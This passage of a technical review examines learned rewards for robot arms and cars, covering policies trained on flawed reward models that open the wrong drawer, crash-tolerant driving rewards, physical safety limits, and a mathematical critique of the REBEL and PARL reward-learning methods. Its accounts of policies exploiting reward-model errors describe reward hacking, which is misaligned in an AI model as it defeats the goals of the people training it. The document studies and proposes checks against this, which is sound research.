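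The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which training on Robometer nearly tripled wrong-drawer openings on a physical arm, also tested a second reward, the simulator's record of task completion. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training on Robometer and in 10% after training on the simulator's record. Each figure comes from three training runs with 40 trials per run. The simulated task and the training algorithm were the same for both rewards, so the difference of 14.2 points, with a margin of about 10, comes from the reward.

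Robometer thus made no false-success errors in one paper but failed in the next. In simulated attempts at the drawer task, its success detector reported success in 89% of those that opened the wrong drawer and 73% of those that succeeded. RoboReward has a similar history. The paper that introduced it reports that an existing model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, mistakenly gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still held above a towel, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot did pull a drawer open. A reward model that does well in one scene therefore needs to be tested again in each new one.

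Learned rewards can also work well on real robot arms. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically trained a success classifier for each task on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, and added more where it made mistakes. With these classifiers as the reward, their system, HIL-SERL, reached a 100% success rate on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. Each classifier covered only one task, and on most tasks a person could take over the arm. Those conditions are much easier for a reward model than open-ended instructions in a cluttered scene.

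Even a single-task classifier is vulnerable to distribution shift. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that a policy can exploit a fixed classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar states unless the negative examples cover the whole state space. *SERL* (2024), which presents software for training on real arms, describes a remedy called VICE, which adds every state the policy visits to the negative examples and updates the classifier after each round. Both papers explain how such exploitation could happen, which is weaker evidence than the drawer and corn examples.

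### What a physical body adds

A robot cannot undo many of its failures. Liang and colleagues collected 100 attempts by a real arm at seven tabletop tasks. Seventy failed, split evenly between irreversible failures, such as drops and spills, and attempts that made too little progress. A simulator resets the scene with almost no effort, but someone has to tidy a real bench. The losses in these tests were small, but the same kind of mistake is serious when the object is expensive or a person is in the way.

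Even fairly low contact forces can do damage. In HIL-SERL's memory-card task, slightly too much force can tilt the card in the gripper and make the insertion fail. Inserting a solid-state drive requires a gentle start to avoid damaging its contact pins. A stronger arm can injure a person. However, the failures described above ended with misplaced corn and the wrong drawer open, so the risk of a wrong reward leading to injury is inferred from what these machines can physically do.

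Exploration is risky even with a perfect reward, because the policy has to try actions before anyone knows how they will turn out. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists unstable contact, stress on the hardware and irreversible failures among the dangers. Human supervision reduces the risk but takes a lot of work. When *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested HIL-SERL on five real tasks, operators controlled the arm for 47% of all steps. Operators also step in to speed up learning, so the figure does not measure how much damage they prevented. A wrong reward adds to the danger because training can make a harmful action more frequent after the policy has tried it, whereas a good reward would make it rarer.

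Rewards based on camera images can also go wrong when the lighting changes. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, changed the lighting in six tasks on two kinds of real arm. After the change, a fixed success classifier agreed poorly with people's confirmations of success, while one that they kept updating from those confirmations recovered. This was a sensing error rather than overoptimisation, because it came from the lighting and not from the policy's training. But a policy that keeps training on the wrong labels can still learn the wrong behaviour.

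Training in simulation avoids much of the wear and danger, but Liu and colleagues note that the resulting policies often fail when they transfer to hardware. In the drawer experiment, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer about as often on the real arm as in simulation, but their success rate was about 10 percentage points lower. With only 120 real trials, the size of this difference is uncertain. The result does show that behaviour learned from a wrong reward can persist on hardware.

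A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a robot's action takes effect as soon as the controller executes it. Some motions are too fast for anyone to correct. In one HIL-SERL task, the arm used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. The HIL-SERL team judged live corrections impractical for this task, so they gave the policy 30 demonstrations beforehand.

Automatic monitors have a similar problem. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to flag a failure whenever its estimate of progress fell or stalled. It caught 77% of failures on average, but also flagged 30% of successful attempts. For drops and spills, the warning came shortly after the event, because the progress estimate falls only once something has gone wrong.

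A robot's motions can be checked before it moves, if it can wait. In another experiment by the same team, a video model generated six possible continuations of the scene, each about 1.6 seconds long, and the robot executed the one that Robometer ranked highest. Success on a cluttered task rose from 20% to 70%, but each decision took about 28 seconds of computation. The check also relies on the reward model itself, so it won't catch the mistake if that model scores the wrong object highly.

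### Wrong rewards in driving research

A wrong reward could do far more harm in a car than in a tabletop arm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Engineers designed the rewards by hand, so the findings concern reward design in general rather than errors in learning from comparisons.

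In one test, Knox and colleagues compared the returns of two imagined trips, one in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine, the trip that ended in a crash had the higher return.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward than driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points if completed and 50 points by the halfway point, a crash loses 200, and staying parked earns 0. A crash halfway then leaves the car with −150 points, so if all crashes happen there, driving earns more on average than parking as long as the car completes over 60% of its trips. At exactly 60%, the car crashes once every 20 kilometres. The crash penalty would have to be a million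 points for driving to earn more than parking only when the car averages over 100,000 kilometres between crashes.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious one, driving earned more than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

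A much larger penalty, the obvious correction, might teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their design process had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. This may have removed the most obvious loopholes, but it tests a reward only against the policies that came up during the adjustments. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research paid too little attention to reward design. It adds that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the surroundings.

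Learning the reward from comparisons does not by itself supply the missing penalty, because the labels record which outcome people prefer but not by how much. Suppose people prefer a completed trip to a parked car and a parked car to a crash, and training settles on a gap of 5 between the total rewards in each pair. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts both preferences with a probability above 99%. But a crash lowers the reward only as much as a completed trip raises it, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking for any car that completes over half its trips, even if it crashes on all the others. A regulariser that shrinks both gaps equally doesn't help, because the ratio between them stays the same.

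### What physical safety limits catch and miss

A controller can limit force, speed and position whatever action the policy chooses, so safety does not have to depend on the reward. For tasks involving contact, HIL-SERL uses an impedance controller, which lets the arm give way like a spring when it meets resistance, and limits how far the target position can get ahead of the arm's actual position. *A Modular Robotic Arm Control Stack for Research* (2020) describes software for Franka arms that includes adjustable virtual walls and simple collision checks. An emergency stop halts the arm regardless of the reward.

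International safety standards take a similar approach. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires a risk assessment, protective stops and emergency stops. Where people work close to a moving robot, the protective measures include keeping a monitored distance and limiting the force and pressure of contact. The 2025 edition includes the material on shared workspaces from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that sets separate contact limits for different parts of the body. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, also lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard whose risk the manufacturer must keep acceptable. A wrong reward could count as this kind of hazard, but the manufacturer still has to discover the error.

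With such limits in place, a wrong reward in a light laboratory arm is unlikely to be catastrophic. How much the limits help depends on what the reward encourages. In one task tested by Mo and colleagues, a real arm had to press a bell from above, because contact from the side could tip the bell over. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so a careless approach that succeeded earned as much as a safe one. Policies trained without an extra signal from human corrections often moved sideways close to the bell. The table compares this with other failures from real and simulated arms.

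| Learned behaviour | Likely effect of physical limits |
|---|---|
| A simulated arm spins because high joint speeds earn reward | A speed limit caps the speed and most of the extra reward |
| A simulated feeding arm moves the spoon behind the patient's head | A virtual wall stops it if someone has placed one there; a force limit only softens contact |
| A real arm approaches a bell from the side | A force limit softens the collision, but the bell may still tip over |
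| A real arm drops corn in the dish rack | None, because the motion is slow and stays inside the workspace |
| A real arm opens the wrong drawer | None, because the motion is much the same as for the right drawer |

Limits work best when the wrong behaviour is fast, forceful or in a forbidden place. They do little about slow, gentle behaviour that is wrong for other reasons. A care robot could hand a patient the wrong medicine without exceeding any limit on speed or force. Tighter limits also restrict useful work, because some tasks need fast movement. To flip an object in a pan, for example, HIL-SERL commanded forces directly to accelerate the arm.

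To catch gentle errors, someone has to test the reward itself, and Luo and colleagues propose a way to do this before training. An evaluator runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, an action on the wrong object or another failure, and scores all the attempts with the reward model. Training should make wrong-object attempts more common if they score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. This prediction was right in all nine of their simulated studies, although they made two of the predictions only after training. On videos of the real arm before reward training, Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.59, against 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

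To repair the reward, the program puts every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place after each simulated attempt, renders the scene again and scores the new images with the same reward model. Opening the wrong drawer then earns little reward, because the new images show that drawer back where it started. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the real arm and succeeded in 18.3%, close to the results of training on true task completion. The repair needs a simulator that can move objects back, and the check can only find kinds of failure that the evaluator thought to label.

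## REBEL: adding the robot's own value to reward learning

REBEL regularises the reward model with agent preference, the value that the learned reward assigns to the robot's own policy. Chakraborty and colleagues published it in December 2023 and revised it in April 2024 and January 2025, changing the formula, its justification and the experiments. They regularise the reward because, in their view, robots have no stable pretrained policy that a KL penalty could hold them to. (An unrelated algorithm for training language models has the same name.)

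### A reward model that changes its own data

The cross-entropy loss treats the labelled clips as fixed, but the reward learned with it determines the next policy, which produces the next clips.

Suppose moving forward and leaning forward always occur together in the first clips of a two-legged robot. One reward model learns to reward speed and another leaning. Both match every label, so they have the same loss. A policy trained on the first will try to walk, while one trained on the second may topple over, but the loss has no term for that difference.

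Chakraborty and colleagues attribute PEBBLE's shortfall on Walker to this omission. New labels let PEBBLE respond to the shift in data, but only after the policy has changed. A method that anticipated the policy change could avoid training the robot on some bad rewards.

### PARL: one optimisation inside another

In PARL, an overlapping team (Chakraborty and colleagues) built this anticipation into the problem. They treat reward learning as *bilevel optimisation*, in which one optimisation problem contains another. In one of their examples, a designer decides where to put a workbench. For each position, a robot arm learns the best way to carry parts there, and the designer wants the position at which the trained arm uses the least energy. To compare two positions, the designer has to know how the arm would behave after training for each.

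For learning from comparisons, the outer problem chooses the reward and the inner problem trains the policy. Write $\nu$ for the reward model's parameters, $\theta$ for the policy's, $V_\nu(\pi_\theta)$ for the policy's value under the learned reward, and $\ell_\nu$ for the log-likelihood of a label, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The problem is then

$$\max_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clips from } \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\big[\ell_\nu\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_\theta V_\nu(\pi_\theta)$$

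The ordinary loss uses clips from an already trained policy, whereas here they come from $\theta^*(\nu)$, the best policy for the reward being considered.

Changing $\nu$ now affects the outer objective in two ways. It changes how well the reward model predicts the labels on a given set of clips, which is the ordinary effect. It also changes the policy, which changes the set of clips. To calculate the second effect, the algorithm has to compute how much the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly.

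For example, a policy might have a single parameter $\theta$, the distance an arm pushes a block. The learned reward is $\nu\theta - c\theta^2/2$, which adds $\nu$ for each unit of distance and subtracts a penalty for effort. The best distance is $\theta^* = \nu/c$, so raising $\nu$ by 0.1 lengthens the push by $0.1/c$. The curvature of the reward around its peak is $c$, so a flatter peak means a larger shift.

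The general formula follows from the fact that the value's gradient with respect to the policy is zero at the best policy. After a small change in the reward it must be zero again at the new best policy, which gives

$$\nabla_\nu \theta^*(\nu) = -\,\nabla^2_{\nu\theta} V_\nu \,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta} V_\nu\big)^{-1}$$

In the pushing example, the first factor is 1 and the second derivative in brackets is $-c$, so the result is again $1/c$. For a neural network, this second derivative is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. A policy with 100,000 weights has a matrix of 10 billion entries, and the formula requires inverting it.

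A-PARL, the algorithm for solving this problem, takes $K$ training steps on the policy, treats the result as the best policy for the current reward, and then updates the reward with the formula. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the outer objective falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, so the algorithm approaches a reward that small changes no longer improve, though it may not be the best reward. The proof assumes a unique best policy for each reward, curvatures that stay away from zero, and exact derivatives rather than noisy estimates from samples. The uniqueness assumption restricts the proof to simple kinds of policy, such as a table of action probabilities. The proof is weak support for using A-PARL with deep networks on a simulated robot.

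The outer objective also has a less obvious weakness. It measures how predictable the labels are on the clips that the policy produces, so a reward can score well by leading the policy to produce clips that are easy to compare. Take a robot that can walk safely or run, and that falls in half of its runs. Two reward models rank the outcomes in the same order:

| | Completed run | Walk | Fall | What the best policy does | Average log-likelihood |
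|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 4 | 0 | Runs | −0.35 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 0 | Walks | −0.69 |

Under model A a run is worth 5 on average, so the robot runs. Half of its pairs then contain one completed run and one fall, and the model predicts those labels almost perfectly. In the other pairs the two clips are equally good, so each pair has a log-likelihood of $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. Under model B every pair shows two equal walks and has this same value. The bilevel objective is therefore higher for model A, even if the people giving the labels would much rather the robot never fell. PARL's general formula allows a further penalty on the reward's parameters, but the penalty that would correct this can't be determined from the comparisons.

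A-PARL did better than PEBBLE and SURF on Walker and on two Meta-World tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. Chakraborty and colleagues averaged five runs and report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples. Simulated teachers, some with human-like flaws, supplied the labels.

The team also watched the trained policies for signs of reward hacking. After 500,000 steps the A-PARL policy opened the door, while the PEBBLE policy got stuck. This is useful evidence about A-PARL's behaviour, but PEBBLE's failure could equally be due to slow learning rather than reward hacking.

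### REBEL's shortcut

REBEL starts from the same bilevel problem and tries to avoid the second derivatives. The January 2025 version does this in three steps.

The first step replaces the inner optimisation with a constraint. A policy is best for a reward exactly when its value under that reward equals the highest value any policy could achieve. So the reward $\nu$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ can both vary, provided that $V_\nu(\pi_\theta)$ is no lower than $V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu)$, the value of the best policy for $\nu$.

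The second step turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$\max_{\nu,\,\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clips from } \pi_\theta}\big[\ell_\nu\big] - \lambda\big(V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu) - V_\nu(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

This objective optimises a reward and a policy together. The reward should predict the labels on that policy's clips, and the objective penalises the pair by $\lambda$ for each unit of learned return that the policy does not obtain.

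The third step assumes that all learned rewards are zero or positive. The policy's value $V_\nu(\pi_\theta)$ can't be negative then, and deleting it can only lower the objective. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clips from } \pi_\theta}\big[\ell_\nu\big] - \lambda V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu)$$

Maximising a lower bound works well when the bound is close to the original objective, but here the two differ by $\lambda V_\nu(\pi_\theta)$. For a given reward, this gap is largest when the policy is the best one for that reward. Its value is then $V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu)$, so the original penalty is zero. For example, if the discount factor is 0.99 and the best policy earns a learned reward of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode, its value is about 100. The shortened objective then subtracts about $100\lambda$, where the original subtracts nothing.

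The deleted term was also the only part that rewarded the policy for earning a high return. The pushing example shows what happens without it. Let $c$ be 1, add 2 to the reward so that it is never negative for pushes up to a distance of 2, and suppose people want the block to move a distance of 1. As a stand-in for the likelihood, use $-(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is highest at that distance. The original penalty works out as

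$$\lambda\big(V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu) - V_\nu(\pi_\theta)\big) = \frac{\lambda}{2}(\nu - \theta)^2$$

The solution is $\theta = 1$ and $\nu = 1$, so the policy pushes the right distance, and a robot trained on the reward would too. With the shortened penalty, $\lambda(\nu^2/2 + 2)$, the solution is $\theta = 1$ and $\nu = 0$. The policy in the formula still pushes the right distance, but a robot trained on that reward wouldn't push at all.

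In real reward learning, the likelihood also depends on $\nu$, so the labels stop the reward from shrinking to nothing. But the shortened objective still doesn't link the policy to the reward. It affects the policy only through the choice of clips, so updating the policy with it would train the robot to produce clips that are easy to label. The robot still needs ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward.

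### What the shortened penalty does to a reward model

The remaining term is still a regulariser, because it makes high rewards expensive. Suppose a robot has two one-step behaviours and a teacher prefers the first to the second, once. With the original penalty and the best policy, the penalty disappears and the likelihood keeps improving as the gap grows. The shortened penalty sets the worse behaviour's reward to 0 and the better one's to the $x$ that maximises

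$$\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} - \lambda x$$

At that point the predicted preference is $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model predicts the label with probability 0.9, and $x$ is about 2.2. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 or more, both rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the label.

This restraint could be useful when labels are scarce. But the same argument would support many other penalties on large rewards, and it doesn't depend on the bilevel problem. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why REBEL should solve the problem of changing data.

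The assumption of non-negative rewards also prevents the shortened objective from rising without limit as rewards are lowered. With clips of equal length, lowering every reward by 1 leaves the likelihood unchanged but reduces the value by about 100 in a long episode, so the objective rises by $100\lambda$. The same change doesn't affect the original penalty, because the constant appears in both values and cancels. PEBBLE's learned rewards range from −1 to 1, so an implementation built on PEBBLE would have to shift that range upwards to satisfy the assumption.

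### The penalty with both values

In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) keep both values in the penalty and work out how large $\lambda$ has to be. If $C$ is twice the largest absolute value of the outer objective, then $\lambda \ge C/\delta$ ensures that, at an exact solution of the penalised problem, the policy falls at most $\delta$ short of the best return. For example, if the average log-likelihood never goes below −5, then $C$ is 10, and this rule gives a $\lambda$ of at least 100 for $\delta = 0.1$.

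So using a penalty with a fixed weight solves a slightly relaxed version of the bilevel problem. In the April 2024 version of REBEL, Chakraborty and colleagues say that the same kind of reformulation involves no approximation, but that claim is too strong when $\lambda$ is finite.

The two methods also need opposite settings of $\lambda$. In Shen and colleagues' method, a larger $\lambda$ brings the policy closer to the best one, but in REBEL a $\lambda$ of 100 would outweigh the labels, as the one-label example shows for any value from 0.5 upwards. Chakraborty and colleagues found in experiments that reducing $\lambda$ improved REBEL, up to a point. It is therefore hard to credit REBEL's success at a small $\lambda$ to a penalty whose guarantee depends on a large one.

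The gradient of the full penalty with respect to the reward's parameters is a difference between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\nu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\nu r_\nu(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\nu r_\nu(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The algorithm needs no second derivatives because a slight change to the best policy hardly affects its return. It can therefore ignore how that policy would shift and count only the direct change in the reward. A training step that reduces the penalty lowers the reward for what the best policy does and raises it for what the current policy does. When the two policies are the same, the changes cancel. REBEL keeps only one half of this update. The January 2025 version lowers the reward, while the two earlier versions, which add agent preference with a plus sign, raise it.

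The penalty vanishes at the best policy, but it can still give the reward model information about the next policy. While the likelihood also affects the policy, the policy settles slightly away from its best point. The information comes from that small distance, which $\lambda$ multiplies.

In the pushing example, the exact bilevel gradient at $\nu = 0$ is 1, so a higher $\nu$ would help. With $\lambda = 10$, the policy settles at a distance of 0.091 and the full penalty gives a gradient of 0.91. With $\lambda = 100$, it gives 0.99. The shortened penalty gives 0 for every $\lambda$, so deleting one value here removes the information that the bilevel problem was meant to supply.

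Keeping both values takes more computation. In each round, the algorithm of Shen and colleagues first trains a separate policy until it is nearly the best one for the current reward. It then compares that policy with the one in the objective, and updates the reward and the objective's policy together. Their alternative, the Bellman penalty, measures how much the policy loses at its first action if it behaves as well as possible afterwards. With this penalty, the required $\lambda$ grows with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ instead of $1/\delta$, so making the tolerance $\delta$ a hundred times smaller multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 instead of 100.

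Their guarantees apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, and the convergence proof assumes smooth functions. Even so, they had to prove properties that earlier penalty methods assumed, because the return in reinforcement learning is not known to satisfy the usual conditions. REBEL's derivation borrows a general bilevel method, so it also needs more justification than the general theory provides.

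Shen and colleagues tested their method in ten randomly generated two-player games, where a leader has to anticipate how a follower will respond. The follower's shortfall from its best response fell to zero, so the penalty worked as intended. They also tested learning from simulated comparisons on Atari video games, using Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method as a baseline. The two methods reached similar final scores on Seaquest, though the older one was less stable. The new method had an advantage on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. None of these tests involved a robot, so they don't show whether the full penalty would beat REBEL at walking or manipulation.

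### How the algorithm runs

REBEL keeps PEBBLE's training loop and changes only the reward model update. In the April 2024 version, the program draws a batch of labelled pairs and calculates their log-likelihood. It then adds the discounted learned reward that the current policy collects, multiplied by $\lambda$, and adjusts the reward model's weights to increase the total. The January 2025 version subtracts this term instead. When $\lambda$ is zero, REBEL is the same as PEBBLE. Both versions add little computation, because the program only has to run the reward model over some of the policy's behaviour and average the results.

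Anyone reimplementing the method would have to fill in some details missing from the April 2024 pseudocode. For the reward update, it cites the formula for training the policy, presumably a misprint for the regularised loss. It also doesn't specify how to estimate the policy's value.

The derivation calls for the best policy under the reward being fitted, but that policy doesn't exist yet while the reward model is training. As a further approximation, REBEL uses the policy trained on the previous reward. This may work well if the reward changes little between updates. After a large change, which is the situation the method was designed for, the old policy's value could be a poor guide to what the next policy will do.

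Chakraborty and colleagues also give a more intuitive reason for including the policy in reward learning. If a robot has to reach a distant goal and none of its early attempts gets near it, people have little basis for preferring one clip to another. A reward that sets a goal partway there would be much easier to learn from.

This is a plausible argument for making rewards learnable, and teachers do set intermediate goals, but it has little to do with overoptimisation. An intermediate goal is wrong if it stays in place, so the labels eventually have to change it to the goal people want the robot to reach. Chakraborty and colleagues don't include a test that separates this benefit from the others.

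### The experiments in three versions

The evidence for REBEL depends on which version one reads.

| Version | Tasks | Runs | Efficiency claim in the abstract | Problem in focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Walker | Not stated | Up to 70% better | Overoptimisation |
| April 2024 | Walker, Cheetah, Door Open, Button Press, and control tasks from camera images | 3 | More than 70% better | Overoptimisation |
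| January 2025 | Walker and Cheetah | 3 | None | Distribution shift |

In the first version, Chakraborty and colleagues report a true return of about 900 out of 1,000 for REBEL on Walker, against about 500 for PEBBLE. SURF scored between the two. They attribute SURF's advantage over PEBBLE to its data augmentation, which REBEL does not use.

The difference is large, but PEBBLE's score is surprisingly low for a method that matched training on the true reward in its original walking and running tests. REBEL's experiments used simulated teachers with human-like faults, and such faults often hurt PEBBLE in the B-Pref benchmark. Fewer or noisier labels could therefore explain much of PEBBLE's shortfall, even if the neglected link between reward and data played no part. REBEL might still handle such labels better, which would be a useful result but a different explanation for its advantage.

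In April 2024 the team added a second locomotion task, two manipulation tasks and control from camera images. They report that REBEL did best in every environment. Their learning curves show the mean and standard deviation of three runs, which is very few for such variable training. If results are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side. The true difference between methods can therefore be uncertain even where the shaded standard deviation bands are clearly separate.

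The headline figure is also hard to interpret. The April 2024 abstract gives 70% as a minimum ("more than 70%"), while the introduction to the same paper gives it as a maximum ("up to 70%"). It is unclear whether a 70% improvement in sample efficiency means 70% fewer steps, which would reduce a million-step task to 300,000 steps, or 70% more progress per step, which would reduce it to about 590,000.

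In the same paper, Chakraborty and colleagues tested two of REBEL's settings. Asking for labels every 10 episodes worked better than every 20. Changing $\lambda$ affected the return considerably, and they conclude that $\lambda$ needs careful tuning. They list sensitivity to such settings among the method's limitations.

The January 2025 version keeps only Walker and Cheetah, and its abstract drops the 70% claim. Removing a result does not show that it was wrong, but anyone who cites the 70% figure or uses REBEL as evidence about manipulation is relying on a version that the team has since replaced. The new emphasis on distribution shift better suits the original diagnosis that the reward model's data change as the policy improves.

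None of the versions tests the explanation directly. They compare REBEL only with PEBBLE and SURF, not with PARL, even though PARL's experiments used three of the same tasks. The 63% and 70% figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show whether the shortcut reduces performance. A more revealing experiment would compare REBEL with a plain penalty on the average size of the learned reward. If both worked equally well, the benefit would come from restraining the reward model in general, not from REBEL's use of the robot's own behaviour.

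The experiments used no human labellers and no physical robot. The learning curves also omit the learned return, so they can't show overoptimisation. Comparing learned returns requires care with REBEL because the regulariser raises or lowers them. A run with a lower learned return might simply have a larger $\lambda$. One solution is to freeze a copy of the reward model, keep training the policy on it, and check whether the learned return keeps rising after the true return starts to fall.

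Choosing $\lambda$ would be harder outside a simulator. In these experiments the researchers could compare settings by the hidden true reward, which is not available when the labels come from people. Fit to the training labels cannot replace it, because $\lambda = 0$ always fits them at least as well as any other value. Someone training a real arm would have to repeat the training for each setting and count how often the door opens.

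## Whether to raise or lower the reward of the robot's own behaviour

REBEL's objective can include agent preference with a plus sign, which raises the learned reward for what the robot already does, or with a minus sign, which lowers it. The sign is not the same in all three versions of the paper. The choice matters most for behaviour that nobody has labelled.

### What the three versions print

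| Version | Printed objective | Explanation in words |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[\ell_\nu] + \lambda V_\nu$ | The term favours a higher value |
| April 2024 | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[\ell_\nu] + \lambda V_\nu$ | The term favours a higher value |
| January 2025 | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[\ell_\nu] - \lambda V_\nu$ (equation 9) | The term favours a higher value |

Here $\ell_\nu$ is the log-likelihood of a label and $V_\nu$ is the value of the robot's policy under the learned reward. In the December 2023 text, Chakraborty and colleagues reason that if the current policy earns a high return under the new reward, the new reward can't be very different from the old one. That doesn't follow, because raising every reward at once also produces a high return.

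The April 2024 version adds a derivation, and its sign is wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues turn the bilevel problem into the maximisation of

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_\nu] + \lambda\big(V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu) - V_\nu(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

The bracket is the amount by which the policy $\pi_\theta$ falls short of the best policy for the reward, so it is never negative. Adding it to a quantity that training maximises encourages the policy to fall short. Penalising the shortfall requires subtracting the bracket, which gives the best policy's value a minus sign. Equation 9 of the January 2025 version has this corrected sign.

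Other parts of the 2025 text don't match equation 9. The prose still describes a higher value as better. Equation 10 is a minimisation, but its log-likelihood has not changed sign, so minimising it as written would select the reward that predicts the labels worst. The algorithm listing includes a step to minimise equation 9, although that equation is a maximisation.

These are probably misprints, but the two possible corrections to the listing lead to opposite methods. If "minimise" should be "maximise", the program lowers the value. If the likelihood should be the cross-entropy loss, as in most code, the program minimises the loss minus $\lambda V_\nu$, which raises the value, as the prose describes.

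The published results do not show which sign the experiments used, because a useful term of either sign could work best at a small $\lambda$. Finding out requires the code behind the learning curves. In a program that minimises a loss, as PEBBLE does, a minus sign in front of the value corresponds to the plus sign written in 2023 and 2024.

### Two behaviours with labels and one without

Suppose people prefer behaviour A to behaviour B nine times in ten. Fix B's reward at 0, call A's reward $x$, and let the robot always do A, so that its value is $x$. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, training maximises

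$$0.9 \ln \sigma(x) + 0.1 \ln \sigma(-x) \pm \lambda x$$

The maximum is where $\sigma(x) = 0.9 \pm \lambda$. Without a regulariser, $x = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, adding the value raises the predicted preference to 0.95 and the reward to about 2.94. Subtracting it lowers them to 0.85 and about 1.73, which is similar to the effect of label smoothing, where the model trains on less certain labels.

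Adding and subtracting miss the observed 90% by the same amount, but adding fails at a smaller $\lambda$. With adding, the reward already rises without limit at $\lambda = 0.1$. Subtracting keeps A above B until $\lambda$ reaches 0.4.

The effect also depends on what the robot is doing. If it always does B, and A's reward is fixed instead while B's varies, adding the term raises B's reward and cuts the predicted preference for A to 0.85. Subtracting the term lowers B's reward and increases the predicted preference for A to 0.95. So subtracting makes the reward model less confident only when the robot already does what people prefer.

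Suppose there is also a behaviour C that nobody has compared with anything. C's reward doesn't appear in the likelihood, so the labels have no direct influence on it, though a neural network still gives C some reward by generalising from other behaviour. If the robot does C in one attempt out of ten, a tenth of C's reward counts towards the value, and the regulariser pushes C's reward steadily up or down. Even a tiny $\lambda$ eventually moves it a long way unless something else stops it, such as weights that C shares with labelled behaviour or a limit on the model's outputs.

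If the robot always does A, the regulariser doesn't act on C. Suppose C has a reward of 2. Without regularisation, the robot stays with A, whose reward is 2.20. Adding the regularisation term raises A's reward to 2.94, so the robot still stays with A. Although subtracting the term looks cautious, it lowers A's reward to 1.73, so the next policy update moves the robot to C, a behaviour that nobody has judged.

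This happens because REBEL uses the current policy's value in place of the best policy's value under each candidate reward. If it used the best policy's value, the regulariser would act on whichever behaviour has the highest reward, whether or not the robot has ever done it.

| Value in the regulariser | Adding | Subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, which does A | A 2.94, C 2: the robot stays with A | A 1.73, C 2: the robot switches to C |
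| Best policy for the candidate reward | A 2.20, C as high as the model allows: the robot tries C | A 1.73, C at most 1.73: the robot has no reason to leave A |

Using the current policy's value in place of the best policy's value therefore reverses the effect of each sign in this example. With the current policy's value, a plus sign reinforces what the robot already does, whereas with the best policy's value it encourages the robot to explore. A minus sign has the opposite effect in each case.

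### Optimism and pessimism

The effects in the last row of the table are called *optimism* and *pessimism*. Where the data leave the reward uncertain, optimism means acting on a high estimate of it, and pessimism means acting on a low one. The better choice depends on whether new data will arrive.

While people keep labelling, overrating a behaviour tends to be corrected, because the robot tries the behaviour and people's labels bring its reward down. An underrated behaviour can stay underrated forever, because the robot never tries it and so nobody labels it. With a fixed set of labels, neither mistake is corrected. An overrated behaviour then ends up in the final policy, whereas underrating one only means missing an improvement.

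Standard methods put a confidence interval around each estimated reward and use the upper end for optimism or the lower end for pessimism. Such intervals are very hard to construct for large neural networks. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid them by adding a value term to reward learning. Their method, VPO, was designed for language models and chooses the reward

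$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big\{ L(r) - s\,\alpha\,J^*(r) \big\}, \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi \big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big\}$$

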